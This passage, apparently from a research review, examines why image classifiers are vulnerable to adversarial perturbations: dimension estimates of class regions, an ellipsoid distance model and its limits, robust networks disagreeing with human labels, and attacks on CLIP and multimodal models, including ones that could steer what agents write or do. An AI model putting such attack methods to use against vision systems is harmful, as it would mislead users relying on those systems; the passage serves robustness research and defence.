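Salvatore and colleagues checked this with a second estimate, based on nearest neighbours. For each sample from a region, they divided the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds a number μ is μ⁻ᵈ, so the median gap between the two distances is about 7% in 10 dimensions but only 0.14% in 500. This method gave about 20 dimensions for photographs and at least 500 for the standard network. The network's figure is a lower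 limit because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, and the estimate was still rising at a million samples.

They use a simple model to explain why a region with many dimensions should be close to everything. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is then about

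(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius, and the second term is zero if R is larger than √(d/6). Two random pictures differ by 1/6 per value in squared distance. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, none of that distance disappears. In the other directions, the ellipsoid reaches out towards the picture and covers some or all of it.

In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. (The formula would give 11 in the second case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores its short axes.)

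Under the model, more robust networks should have class regions that have fewer dimensions and lie farther from a random picture. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The squared distance rose from nearly zero for the regions with the most dimensions to about 600 for those with the fewest. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250 and the nearest-neighbour estimate about 150. Almost all samples still looked like static. But in a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and those regions had participation ratios of only 80 to 140. The same trends appeared for nine ImageNet classes, where samples from the more robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

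This account combines the geometric explanation with the one about training. In a space with many dimensions, a class region that spreads widely in nearly every direction comes close to every picture. Whether it spreads that way depends on training, since the participation ratio of the best networks is about a twelfth of a standard network's. The theorems about spheres and cubes hold for every classifier once the data are spread widely enough, so a designer cannot avoid the limits they prove by changing the training.

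### Does the dimension explain the weakness?

The comparison with photographs is unfair because it includes every input that the network accepts as a member of the class, but only photographs on the human side. People would still recognise a cat in a photograph with a little noise added in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of pictures that people call cats also has some width in every direction. A robust classifier needs such width around each photograph.

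The distance to a region therefore depends on its size as well as its dimension. In the formula, an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 is at a squared distance of 468 from a random picture, almost as far as an ellipsoid with 20 dimensions, at 509. With the radii from the simulation, an ellipsoid with 250 dimensions is at 470. Going from the dimension of the best networks (250) to that of photographs (20) would increase the distance itself, rather than its square, by only 4%. If the model were right, the best networks would have almost nothing left to gain from lower dimension, yet attacks still succeed on a quarter of the pictures.

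Starting the search from random noise also inflates the dimension. A standard network needs only a tiny change to classify any picture as a truck, so samples that start from photographs of other things still look like photographs. Their participation ratio should be close to 10, instead of 3,060, for the same class region. The noise doesn't explain the link between robustness and distance, however. When Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the truck class starting from such photographs, the distances were slightly shorter, but the networks ranked in much the same order.

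The low figures for robust networks are also hard to interpret. A cloud of samples that kept all of its starting noise would have a participation ratio of only about 240 if ten directions shared a fifth of the total variance equally. The robust networks' samples do vary less in some directions, so this effect can't fully explain the low figures. But their main directions of variation match those of photographs barely better than chance.

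Differences in confidence also complicate the comparison. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to the CIFAR-10 pictures they label correctly, while standard networks often assign more than 95%. The search stops at 90% confidence for both, so in a robust network it has to exceed the confidence assigned to a typical photograph. This would lengthen the distance even if robustness had no effect.

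Finally, the evidence from the 18 networks is only correlational. Adversarial training lowers the dimension, but it also changes the network's confidence, the steepness of its outputs and the patterns it relies on. None of the 18 was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. A better test would be to train a network to have compact class regions without showing it any attacked pictures, then run AutoAttack on it.

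### Where robust networks and people disagree

A robust network's boundaries between categories might still differ from people's. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42% to 62%. For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator's possible outputs for pictures that the two labelled differently, such as one that was a lion to one classifier and a race car to the other. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a share of the 1,008 pictures.

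Each classifier agreed with people about half the time, while the majority choice of other people predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagreed and a person had to agree with exactly one of them. The experiment therefore shows only that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the others.

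The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative, because these classifiers weren't used to choose the pictures. The classifiers agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues had picked the images to confuse robust networks, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. Still, the images came from a generator of realistic pictures, so meaningless noise can't explain the disagreement. Robust accuracy only measures how well a network handles small changes to photographs, and a network can improve on it without learning how people classify other images.

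### Attacked images in multimodal models

Multimodal models take in pictures as well as text. Many use an image encoder such as CLIP, which turns a picture into a list of features and was trained so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. An attacker who can alter those features with a faint change to the picture may affect everything the model then writes or does.

Salvatore and colleagues found in March 2026 that CLIP has this weakness in an extreme form. They adjusted random noise until its features closely matched a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". CLIP typically scores a real photograph at about 0.3 for similarity to a simple description, and random noise at about 0.25. The adjusted pictures scored at least 0.6 but still looked like noise to a person. They varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio. The same was true when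 the phrase was a string of random letters, so the dimension is not a measure of how well CLIP understands a concept. The 0.6 threshold is twice the score of a typical photograph, so the region of images that reach it may contain no ordinary photographs.

The classifiers built on CLIP that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked in June 2026 also failed under very small changes. *Auto-ART* cites work that found systematic weaknesses in how agents, which act on what they see, match words to parts of a picture and use tools.

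Attacks can also carry over from one system to another. GPT-4 correctly labelled only 44% of the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures that had been altered to fool a different network, while people correctly labelled 64%. GPT-4 was not tested on the unaltered versions, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from the attack.

Adversarial training helps here too. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model from scratch on attacked pictures from the web, then used it in a model that answers questions about images and trained that on attacked pictures as well. Compared with the best earlier defences, robustness improved by about 20% for ImageNet classification, 30% for captions and 20% for answering questions. The new models also recognised unaltered pictures better than the models they were compared with, and hallucinated less. Earlier defences mostly gave an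 already trained CLIP model a short period of adversarial training, so some of the weakness of multimodal models may come from adding robustness late.
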